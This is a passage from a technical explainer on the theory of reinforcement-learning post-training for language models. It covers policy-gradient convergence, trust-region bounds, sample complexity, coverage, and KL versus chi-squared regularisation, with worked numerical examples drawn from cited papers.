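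Oh and colleagues, who extended the formula to random tool outputs, also tested such log-ratios as scores for agents. Each log-ratio compared a released model with an earlier checkpoint, usually the base model. A model made eight attempts at each task, and they used the score to select one. The table gives average success rates over four benchmarks.

| Selection method | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
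| Average of all eight attempts | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Best separately trained reward model | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Log-ratio | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect selection | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The gains over a single attempt without random sampling came entirely from two of the four benchmarks, an online shop and an airline's customer service. On the other two, the single attempt did at least as well. Oh and colleagues also chose the best way of combining token scores separately for each task, although they report that one fixed method still beat the alternatives.

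The same scores partly predicted whether an agent would succeed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions rated 0.72 to 0.87 on the airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on a set of retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, did better on the retail tasks for three of the four models, at 0.85 to 0.90.

These experiments rely on the released models being close to the optimum of a KL-regularised objective, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check. They argue that the theory also covers algorithms that clip updates instead of penalising divergence. Their proof assumes that clipping keeps the final policy's probabilities close to the reference policy's, but in practice clipping limits only the size of each update. Even a final policy close to the reference need not be a Gibbs policy.

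A smaller experiment shows how much the choice of reference matters. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, so they knew the true reference, and used log-ratios to select one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where every move has a predictable result, selecting with the true reference found a successful attempt at all 64 puzzles. Using the base model instead improved on random selection by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, both references helped by similar amounts but fell far short of perfect selection, since a move's advantage measures whether it was a good choice, not whether the player was then lucky.

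## Does each training step still improve the policy?

Most algorithms for language models estimate the gradient of expected reward and take a small step along it. The *policy gradient theorem* gives a formula for this gradient. Let J be the expected reward and π(y) the policy's probability of response y. Then

∇J = ∇ Σ π(y)R(y) = Σ R(y)∇π(y) = Σ π(y)R(y)∇log π(y) = **E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]**

The derivation relies on the identity ∇π = π∇log π, which holds for any differentiable policy, and on the reward not depending on the policy's parameters. It does not require the policy to be a table with a separate entry for each state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) states the general version for MDPs, which Sutton and colleagues published in 2000. In that version, each action's weight can be its *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),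 which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

In the yes-or-no example from the first section, suppose the shared probability of "yes", p, is the logistic function of a parameter θ. Prompt A contributes p(1 − p) to the gradient and prompt B contributes −0.6p(1 − p), so the average is 0.2p(1 − p). This equals the derivative of the expected reward, 0.3 + 0.2p, with respect to θ, so the gradient automatically accounts for the compromise between the two prompts.

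If the gradient is not zero, a small enough step along it raises J. The more sharply J curves, the smaller the step must be. For a tabular policy with one state and rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues prove that a step size of 2/5 is small enough. No one knows the corresponding number for a large network. Real training also estimates the gradient from samples, so a single step can lower J even when the average step would raise it.

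*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) explains that the usual guarantee for general policies is that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point can be a poor policy. In the earlier example with three responses and one parameter, training steadily increased the objective but ended at the wrong response.

### Tabular policies get there eventually

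Agarwal and colleagues prove a stronger result for tabular softmax policies, which have one adjustable number per action, converted into probabilities. With exact gradients and starting states that cover the whole problem, gradient ascent converges to the best policy. Their theorem does not bound how long this takes.

Mei and colleagues add a convergence rate. After t updates, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives the best action at any point in training. They illustrate the role of c with three actions that earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1.

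| Starting probabilities | Initial push on best action | Initial push on second-best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | 0.042 | 0.007 | Close to the best policy after 100 updates |
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | 0.009 | 0.038 | Over 7,000 updates to leave the second-best action |

The gradient for each action is its probability times its advantage. From the second starting point, the second-best action's probability grows fastest because it starts out higher than the best action's. Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action's advantage is only about 0.1. Its probability is also tiny, so its gradient is very small.

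If every action starts equally likely, the bound becomes 5K²/t for K actions. With 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, it is uninformative until about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ updates. A pretrained model starts with much more probability on good responses, and when many responses are equally good, c is their combined probability. But a prompt with a success rate of 0.1% still has a c of at most 0.001, so the bound is uninformative for roughly the first million updates.

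Convergence can be much slower in problems with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of states with at most three actions each. Even with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy, the time to learn each main state is at least on the order of the time for the main state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one main state takes 1,000 updates, those two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. This shows that a guarantee of eventual convergence can be useless in practice. It doesn't predict how long language model training takes, because the chain is a worst case and doesn't resemble a tree of prefixes.

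Two changes give faster rates in the tabular setting, but neither rate carries over well:

- Adding a reward for randomness (entropy) makes the error shrink exponentially, as Mei and colleagues prove. The exponent is proportional to the smallest probability of any action. With 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses, that is at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰.
- The *natural policy gradient* multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its advantage, so a rare good action grows by the same factor as a common one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it comes within ε of the best value in 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, whatever the number of states and actions. That is 2,000 updates for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. With function approximation, their bound gains an error term that further updates cannot remove. This term grows when the best policy often visits states that are rare in training.

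### When rewards barely vary

A correct gradient can also be too small to be useful. If the policy's likely responses to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward, their advantages are close to zero. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, raised to the power 2/3. The theorem covers any network that produces token probabilities with a softmax, and it applies even when the average reward is far from the maximum.

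If a tabular policy gives the only correct response a probability p of 0.001, the gradient of expected reward with respect to that response's parameter is p(1 − p), or about 0.001. The gradient for supervised training on the same response is 1 − p, or about 0.999, which is a thousand times larger.

The sampling experiments in the first section showed that models learn slowly when they rarely produce a rewarded response. To test whether small gradients alone also slow learning, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs whose rewards barely varied at the start of training, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

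They also studied seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, and found many such inputs in three of them. On NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a text, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised training came first. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not help. A supervised stage with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps was enough to reach 96% of the reward obtained with full supervised training. These models are small by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

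When a prompt's rewards barely vary, scaling up the whole batch's update does not help, because prompts with more varied rewards still dominate it. GRPO helps individual prompts by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, but only if the sampled rewards differ. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success.

The same problem affects the choice of reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is the initial variance of the reward model's scores, averaged over the training prompts. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this minimum time 10 times longer.

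For example, suppose a policy produces a good response about half the time, a bad one about half the time, and a terrible one once in a billion attempts. One reward model scores these responses 1, 0.99 and 0, which ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly ranks the terrible response above the bad one. But the second model gives a gradient about 100 times larger towards the good response, so with ordinary policy gradient the policy initially improves faster using the less accurate model. For tabular policies, the paper proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. In its experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward with more variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

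### When the step is too large

With right-or-wrong rewards, *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* gives a condition for a single step to help. Let J now be the success rate on one prompt. A step of length η changes the log-odds of success, ln(J/(1 − J)), by about

mη, with an error of at most Cη².

Here m measures how well the step points from incorrect responses towards correct ones, and C depends on how quickly the policy's probabilities change with its parameters. The first term is larger when η is below m/C. Above that, even a step in the right direction can overshoot.

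For a policy that writes one token at a time, C grows with response length T. If the other quantities stay fixed, the safe step is proportional to m(1 − J)/T, so doubling the response length halves the safe step. The paper also constructs a problem in which every update points in the right direction, but the steps are so large that the success rate falls at every update until it reaches zero.

GRPO with length normalisation takes steps proportional to m√(J(1 − J))/T. These steps scale correctly with length, but their ratio to the safe step grows as √(J/(1 − J)). The ratio is 1 when the success rate J is 50%, 3 at 90% and about 10 at 99%. The paper suggests that this growth may explain why training with a fixed learning rate can stall below 100%. Dr. GRPO's steps, proportional to mJ(1 − J), shrink fast enough near 100% but do not adjust for length.

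In GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three mathematics datasets, accuracy rose with the accumulated value of mη roughly as the theory predicts. This supports the formula for progress more than the threshold. Developers also cannot calculate the threshold in advance, because C is unknown for a real network.

### The data come from a slightly different policy

The policy gradient theorem averages over responses from the current policy, but training data never come from exactly that policy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe three causes:

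- **Different software.** Developers sample responses with fast inference engines such as vLLM and compute gradients with separate training software. The two add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c).
- **Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which ones it uses, and this can change a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001.
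- **Lag.** Large systems generate and train in parallel, so responses often come from parameters that are several updates old.

Many systems also use each batch for several updates, which moves the policy further from the one that generated the data.

Let μ be the sampling policy and π the policy being trained. Weighting each response y by π(y)/μ(y) would correct the average exactly. But this weight is a product of per-token ratios, and 1,000 ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, so the estimate would be extremely noisy. Algorithms such as GRPO therefore weight each token by its own ratio. This corrects for how often the new policy chooses that token after a given prefix, but not for how often it reaches the prefix.

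### Deriving the trust region bound

The *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, shows what this leaves out. In plain text, the advantage of a token under μ is the change in value that it causes, V(sa) − V(s). As in reward shaping, these changes add up over a response to R − V(prompt). Averaging over responses from π gives

**J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[sum of the advantages under μ]**

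Let g(s) be the advantage under μ, averaged over the tokens that π chooses at prefix s. The true improvement is the sum of g over positions, averaged over prefixes that π produces. The trainer only has prefixes from μ, so it uses the *surrogate* improvement, which is the same sum averaged over those prefixes.

In the earlier two-token example, xx earns 1, xy earns 0, and both responses that start with y earn 0.6. Let μ choose x half the time at every step. The new policy chooses x with probability 0.9 at the first step and again after x, but matches μ after y. Its first choice has an average advantage of −0.04, and its second has an average advantage of 0.4 after x and 0 after y. The true improvement is −0.04 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.32. The surrogate gives only −0.04 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, because it weights the second choice by how often μ starts with x, not how often the new policy does.

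To bound this error, let ε be the largest *total variation* between the two policies' next-token distributions at any prefix. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of T tokens:

- Under μ, the average advantage is zero, so g depends only on the difference between the two policies and is at most 2ε in size.
- Before position t there are t − 1 tokens, so the distributions of prefixes have a total variation of at most (t − 1)ε.
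- Changing the distribution of prefixes can therefore change the average of g by at most 2 × 2ε × (t − 1)ε.

Adding this up over all positions gives a maximum error of 2T(T − 1)ε². By Pinsker's inequality, ε² is at most δ/2, where δ is the largest KL divergence at any prefix, so the error is at most T(T − 1)δ. If the surrogate improvement is larger than this bound, the new policy must be better. The *trust region* is the set of new policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable.

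The derivation applies to any network because it depends on the two policies' probabilities, not their parameters. But at language model scale, the bound is too loose to be informative. Li and colleagues calculate that with 4,096 tokens and δ = 10⁻⁴, the classical bound is 1,677, although the reward can never change by more than 1.

### How close would the policies have to be?

Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds. One uses the fact that the total variation between prefixes grows with the square root of the accumulated KL divergence, and another uses D, the KL divergence between whole responses. The table gives each bound's value for 4,096 tokens and the largest δ at which it would fall to 1.

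| Bound | Formula | Value at δ = 10⁻⁴ | δ needed for a bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Square-root growth | (4/3)T^(3/2)δ | 35 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Whole-response, D = 0.01 | 2T√(δD) | 8.2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

If ε is 0.005 and the total variation between whole responses is 0.05, a version of the last bound that uses total variation directly gives 4.1. This is about 400 times better than the classical bound, but still vacuous. With D fixed at 0.01, the whole-response bound requires δ to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. At that δ, D could be at most 4,096 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.006, so the square-root bound is more useful there and permits a δ nearly twice as large.

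An error bound of 1 is still far too weak to guarantee that an ordinary training step improves the policy. If the surrogate predicts an improvement of 0.01, the error bound has to be below 0.01. With D = 0.01, the whole-response formula would require δ to be below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound on the possible loss. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new policies' distributions over whole responses, which is at most √(D/2). With D = 0.01, no update can lower the expected reward by more than about 0.07. But the bound limits gains and losses equally, so it cannot show that an update helped.

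### Masking whole responses

*Trust Region Masking* discards any response in which the KL divergence at some token exceeds a threshold. In experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, a threshold of 0.05 kept training stable, as did a second version that discarded responses whose average divergence per token exceeded 0.001. Ordinary clipping made training less stable. Looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002 failed when used alone but worked when combined.

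The threshold of 0.05 is about 17,000 times larger than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ needed for a bound of 1. At that threshold, even the improved bounds would be about 2,600 for a 4,096-token response. The average threshold of 0.001 would allow a total divergence of about 4 over such a response. Li and colleagues also tracked the difference between the two policies in the average log-probability of each response's tokens. Positive and negative differences can cancel in that average, so the gap can be small even when the largest divergence is not.

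Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking cannot create the guarantee where it was missing. The bound assumes that every reachable prefix is within the threshold, in which case there is nothing to mask. Leaving out responses does not change whether the policies meet that condition. Masking is still useful for removing noisy updates, and Li and colleagues recommend an acceptance rate above 70% as a check on the assumption. They also prove a bound that does not need the assumption, but it subtracts the rejection rate from the guaranteed improvement, so rejecting 30% of responses would lower the guarantee by at least 0.3.

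Discarding whole responses also removes long answers more often than short ones. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, 95% of 500-token responses are kept, but only 66% of 4,096-token responses are. The paper proposes versions based on averages to reduce this bias.

### What a vacuous bound is still good for

The bounds show which quantity an algorithm should control, even when they give no usable limit for it. They depend on how much probability moves across the whole distribution. GRPO's clipping, which comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually limits only the sampled token's probability ratio, to between about 0.8 and 1.2. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how different these two measures can be.

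| Token's old and new probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Clipping limits the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | About 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No |

DPPO blocks an update that would push the policy further away when the estimated divergence already exceeds a threshold. The simplest version estimates divergence using only the change in the sampled token's probability. With several Qwen3 models, including one with 30 billion parameters, DPPO trained faster and more stably on mathematics than GRPO. It also raised a learned reward faster in two RLHF experiments.

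In a smaller test of which parts of the theory matter, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already sometimes solve. A stable algorithm should therefore reach 100% accuracy on them. Methods without a trust region collapsed even at learning rates around 10⁻⁶, as the gap between the sampling and training policies grew. DPPO reached nearly perfect accuracy.

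The bound also compares π with the policy that generated the data. Many programs instead recompute the old probabilities with the training software and measure the change from those. When Qi and colleagues changed only this in DPPO, so that it used recomputed probabilities, training collapsed. Using the sampler's own probabilities also saves about a quarter of the training compute, because it skips the recomputation.

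The theory is less helpful for choosing between remedies. Li and colleagues argue that a trainer must discard the whole response, because masking single tokens leaves the largest divergence unchanged. Their reasoning is correct for the bound, but DPPO masks single tokens and still trains stably. Qi and colleagues offer a second bound that depends on the average divergence instead of the largest. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, it subtracts a penalty from the surrogate improvement equal to four times the total variation summed over the response. The surrogate improvement is at most twice that sum, so this bound cannot guarantee an improvement, however small the divergence.

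The thresholds that work come from experiments. In the same 1.5-billion-parameter test, Qi and colleagues stabilised an otherwise unconstrained method by blocking only updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which were at most 0.5% of all updates. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed. Even if the 0.5 threshold limited the total variation at every prefix, the classical bound for a 4,096-token response would be about 8.4 million.

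## How much data do the guarantees require?

The improvement bounds in the previous section assume that the trainer knows the advantages exactly. In practice, the trainer estimates rewards from a limited number of responses or comparisons, and the estimates can be wrong. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the tabular bound on the number of samples is SA/((1−γ)³ε²), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. For the thermostat in the first section, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 8 million samples.

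Chi and colleagues give a bound for a learner with only a fixed dataset. It replaces the number of actions with a coefficient for how well the dataset matches the optimal policy, which equals 1 when the optimal policy produced the data. But the bound still depends on the number of states, which is around 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for a single prompt, so it would not be useful for a language model even with perfect demonstrations.

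### Counting candidates instead of states

Newer theory removes the state count by limiting the learner to a class of candidate policies or reward functions. Suppose a developer wants to pick the best of K policies, tries each of them on the same n prompts, and gives every response a reward between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, all K estimates are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

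n ≥ ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²).

The number of prompts required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and doesn't depend on the number of states. When ε and δ are both 0.05, a million candidates require about 3,500 prompts, and a trillion require about 6,300.

For a whole neural network, even the logarithm of the class size is large. It is about 9 × 10¹⁰ for a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters. That is far smaller than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, but a bound proportional to it would still require tens of billions of comparisons. A reward model that scores a response with a weighted sum of d fixed features needs far fewer, because d replaces the logarithm in the bound. Liu, Shi and Sun put d at 12,288 for GPT-3 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B.

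Most of these results also assume that the true reward function or the optimal policy is realisable. DPO could lose reward on perfect data because this assumption failed.

Even a small, realisable class does not guarantee that the learner needs little data. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* gives the example of a binary tree with a reward hidden at one leaf. With 20 choices there are 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, and the logarithm of that number is only about 14. But a failed attempt rules out just one path, so the learner has to try about half of them on average. Hoeffding's inequality does not help, because trying one path gives no estimate for the others.

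### What coverage measures

*Coverage* describes how much the available responses reveal about a different policy. Suppose that all the data come from the reference policy and a trainer wants to know the average reward of another policy π. Weighting each response by w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) gives an estimate that is correct on average. With rewards between 0 and 1, its variance is at most the average of w² under the reference, which equals

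**C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]**

A trainer with data from the reference policy may need about C^π times as many samples as it would with data from π itself. C^π is the average, over responses drawn from π, of each response's probability under π divided by its probability under the reference policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this average as its coverage coefficient. It is 1 for the reference policy and 100 for a policy that always gives a single response to which the reference policy assigns a probability of 1%.

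Theorems differ in which policies the data must cover. Under *single-policy* coverage, the data requirement grows with C^π for one good policy that the learner is meant to match. Under *all-policy* coverage, it grows with the largest C^π in the class. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) states a stricter condition, global coverage, which limits the probability ratio for every possible policy and response. Among 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses, at least one has a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ or less, and some policy always gives that response, so the limit must be at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. That is as large as the table the theory was meant to avoid.

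The same paper also describes a local version of the condition, which applies only to policies within some KL divergence of the reference. For text, this is only slightly weaker. For example, if a response has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, a policy that gives it 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference has a divergence of only about 0.40, but the probability ratio for that response is 10¹⁸. A local condition is realistic only if the policy class also excludes such policies.

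### Can a developer check these assumptions?

Nobody can test realisability directly, because that would require knowing the true reward or the optimal policy. If a model trained on plenty of data still predicts new comparisons poorly, that is evidence against realisability. Good predictions are weaker evidence for it, because they only cover responses like those in the dataset.

Coverage is easier to check when a program can verify answers. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, keeping only its correct responses gives a policy with C^π = 1/p, and no other policy that is always correct has a lower coefficient. Success rates of 50%, 10% and 0.1% correspond to coefficients of 2, 10 and 1,000. A developer can estimate these coefficients by sampling, but sampling stops working where coverage is worst. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.3%,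 but it could be 0.1% or practically zero.

For open-ended tasks, a developer can compute the probability ratio between two known models but does not know the ideal policy. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in pretraining, where developers generally cannot estimate how well a model covers its training distribution because the true probabilities of the training texts are unknown. An exception is a model that learns from another model whose probabilities are available.

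### A one-in-a-million response

In the second section's example, one response in a million earns 1, the others earn 0, and β is 0.05. If a single response accounts for that one-in-a-million chance, the Gibbs policy multiplies its odds by 485 million, to about 485 to 1. The optimal model would therefore give this response 99.8% of the time.

A trainer sampling from the reference policy needs a million attempts on average to find the good response, and has a 37% chance of missing it in exactly a million attempts. Until it appears, every observed reward is 0, as if no good response existed. A trainer who has never seen the response cannot apply the formula for the optimum, even though the formula is exact.

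Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that this cost is unavoidable in the worst case for algorithms that find responses by sampling from models. The number of samples must be at least of order

min{M, exp(R/β)},

where M is the largest ratio between a response's Gibbs probability and its reference probability, and R is the highest possible reward. In the example, M is about a million and exp(R/β) is 485 million, so the bound is about a million. If β were 0.1, the bound would fall to about 22,000. The response would be just as hard to find, but the optimal policy would give it only 2% of the time, so missing it would matter less.

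The number of reward labels can be much smaller than the number of samples. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm called XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. For policies built from d fixed features, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² labels, whatever the coverage, but no one knew how to carry out its optimisation step efficiently. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which uses the reference policy to narrow down the responses worth exploring. It needs few labels, and its running time grows polynomially with the coverage coefficient. Using fewer labels saves money when each label requires a person or a slow experiment, but not when sampling is the main expense.

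A developer can avoid the need for so many samples by supplying the response directly, as in the first section's experiments with a film quotation. The lower bound does not apply to models that had extra training on the quotation, because they did not have to find it by sampling.

Much milder cases also waste samples, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of eight responses, and still in 53% of groups of 64.

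### A good fit can produce a bad policy

A reward model learns from comparisons between particular responses, but the policy may later choose others. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a small example where this causes lasting harm. The reward of a response is u times its first feature plus v times its second, with true weights u = −1 and v = 0.1.

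| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | 1, 0 | −1 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | one with B |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | none |

A and B differ only in the second feature, so their many comparisons determine v accurately. The single comparison between B and C is the only evidence about u. B wins that comparison by chance 27% of the time, which makes the best-fitting u positive. The reward model then ranks A or B first, although D is better than either by at least 1.

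Collecting more comparisons between A and B does not reduce this risk. Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1. Yet the reward model looks more accurate as n grows, because it predicts all but one of the comparisons well.

Their remedy is *pessimism*. The learner considers every pair of weights reasonably consistent with the data, scores each policy by the lowest reward any of those pairs gives it, and picks the policy with the best score. A and B get low scores because their advantage over C depends on u, which is very uncertain. D's advantage over C depends only on v, so the learner chooses D once it has enough data, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

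D does well even though no annotator saw it, because it differs from C in the same way that A differs from B, and the existing comparisons cover that difference. With function approximation, coverage is about directions in feature space, so a response can be well covered without appearing in the data. If each response had its own feature, this would be impossible, and the learner would depend on how the comparisons connect the responses.

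For a linear reward with d fixed features, learned from n comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss is of order √(d/n) times a coefficient that depends on how well the data cover the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.2. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 41 million comparisons. The number needed for a small loss could be much higher, because the constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The bound also assumes fixed features, but training usually changes them. For nonlinear rewards, the paper's error bound contains a term that does not vanish as n grows.

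### Is the KL penalty pessimistic enough?

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They suggest that a penalty for leaving the reference policy has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Huang and colleagues prove that one such penalty, the KL penalty, is too weak for this.

They argue that if a reward model's errors on reference responses have a typical size e, its average error on responses from π can be as large as about e√(C^π). A suitable penalty would therefore grow with C^π, but the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. For a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁶, C^π is a million, while the KL divergence is 13.8.

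Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, β times C^π, to the KL penalty. Their method, χPO, requires little change to DPO. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips extreme values. With only a KL penalty, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β). With both penalties, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million with the KL penalty alone and about 21 with both.

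One of their examples has four responses. With 1,000 comparisons in the dataset, the setup is as follows.

- A safe response has a reference probability of 50% and a reward of 0.5.
- X and Y each have a reference probability of 0.05%. X has a reward of 1, and Y has a reward of 0.
- A poor response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0.

The reward model allows only two possibilities, that X is excellent and Y is worthless or the reverse, and the data must determine which is true. If the responses are sampled from the reference policy, there is a 13.5% chance that neither X nor Y appears in any comparison. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and the trained reward model may rate Y as the excellent one. The table shows the results in that case when β is 0.05.

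| Policy | Safe response | Y | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| Optimum with KL penalty | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| Optimum with combined penalty | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

With the KL penalty alone, the policy ends up far worse than the reference. If the reward model had scored X higher instead, the KL-regularised policy would earn 0.98 and the pessimistic policy would still earn about 0.50. If the reward model were equally likely to favour X or Y, both methods would earn the same average reward, so in this example pessimism only reduces the risk of a very low reward.

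A larger β would also have helped. Even when the reward model picks Y, the KL-regularised policy earns 0.47 with β = 0.15. Huang and colleagues need a more complicated construction to show that in some problems no value of β works well for DPO.

Their positive result assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference policy wrote the compared responses, and that the class contains the optimal policy for the combined penalty. It also assumes that differences in the policy's implicit reward never exceed some limit V. With a suitable β, χPO then falls short of any chosen policy π by at most an amount of order

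V e^(2R) √(C^π log|Π| / n),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Only π has to be well covered, whereas DPO's requirement grows with the worst-covered policy in the class.

The factor e^(2R) is about 7 when rewards range up to 1, but about 22,000 when they range up to 5. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley-Terry model. When one response almost always wins, comparisons give little information about how much better it is. The best β also depends on C^π, which the developer usually does not know. Without it, the error bound grows with C^π instead of its square root.

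In the one-in-a-million example, pessimism limits improvement even when the reward model is exactly right. With the combined penalty and β = 0.05, the optimal policy raises the good response's probability only from 0.0001% to about 0.0018%. The method protects the policy from falsely high rewards by limiting how much it can favor rare responses, including those that deserve a high reward.

### Faster rates near the optimum

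For most of these results, halving the error takes four times as much data, because the error shrinks as 1/√n. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* cites a faster rate of order 1/n that Zhao and colleagues proved in 2024 for the KL-regularised objective.

The identity for the Gibbs policy explains why this is possible. The shortfall is proportional to a KL divergence, which grows with the square of the reward error when the error is small. In the first section's example with two responses and β = 0.5, if the reward model overestimates the difference in reward by 0.1, the policy falls short by 0.00095. An overestimate of 0.05 gives a shortfall of 0.00025, about a quarter as much. Reward errors typically shrink as 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/n.

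The faster rate applies to the regularised objective, not to average reward alone, and only once reward errors are small compared with β. At β = 0.001, an error of 0.01 can change the odds between two responses by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Errors would have to fall well below 0.001 before the faster rate applied. Coverage is also still necessary, because a reward model can be accurate on the responses in its training data but badly wrong on those the new policy is most likely to produce.

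### Feedback on steps or on outcomes

The binary tree also shows what *process feedback*, which judges individual steps, can add to *outcome feedback*, which judges only the final result. Suppose a solution requires 20 choices in a row, and the model makes each one correctly half the time. With only outcome feedback, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a checker immediately flags each wrong choice and the trainer lets the model try again from the same point, each step takes two tries on average, so a complete solution takes about 40 single-step tries.

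For algorithms that explore one step at a time, Foster and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed depends on coverage of individual tokens instead of whole responses. The result requires additional assumptions about the form of the value functions. In the example, the coverage coefficient is 2 for tokens and about a million for whole responses. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* proves an exponential worst case for outcome rewards, which still applies without such assumptions or feedback on individual steps.

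A theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems to conflict with this. The paper proves that, under standard coverage assumptions, learning from feedback on outcomes requires no more data than learning from feedback on each step, apart from factors that grow polynomially with episode length.

The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes coverage, which is hard to satisfy on a token tree. The last prefix of a response contains nearly the whole response, so data that cover every step of a good solution must also cover the complete solution. In the 20-choice example, a fixed dataset of the model's own attempts has a coverage coefficient of about a million, whether or not a checker has labelled the steps. Process feedback saves so many attempts because the trainer can use it while collecting data to keep a correct beginning and continue from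 there.

### Does coverage predict what training achieves?

Chen and colleagues study coverage with *Best-of-N*, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Their *coverage profile*, Cov_N, is the probability that a response sampled from a good policy is at least N times as likely under that policy as under the model.

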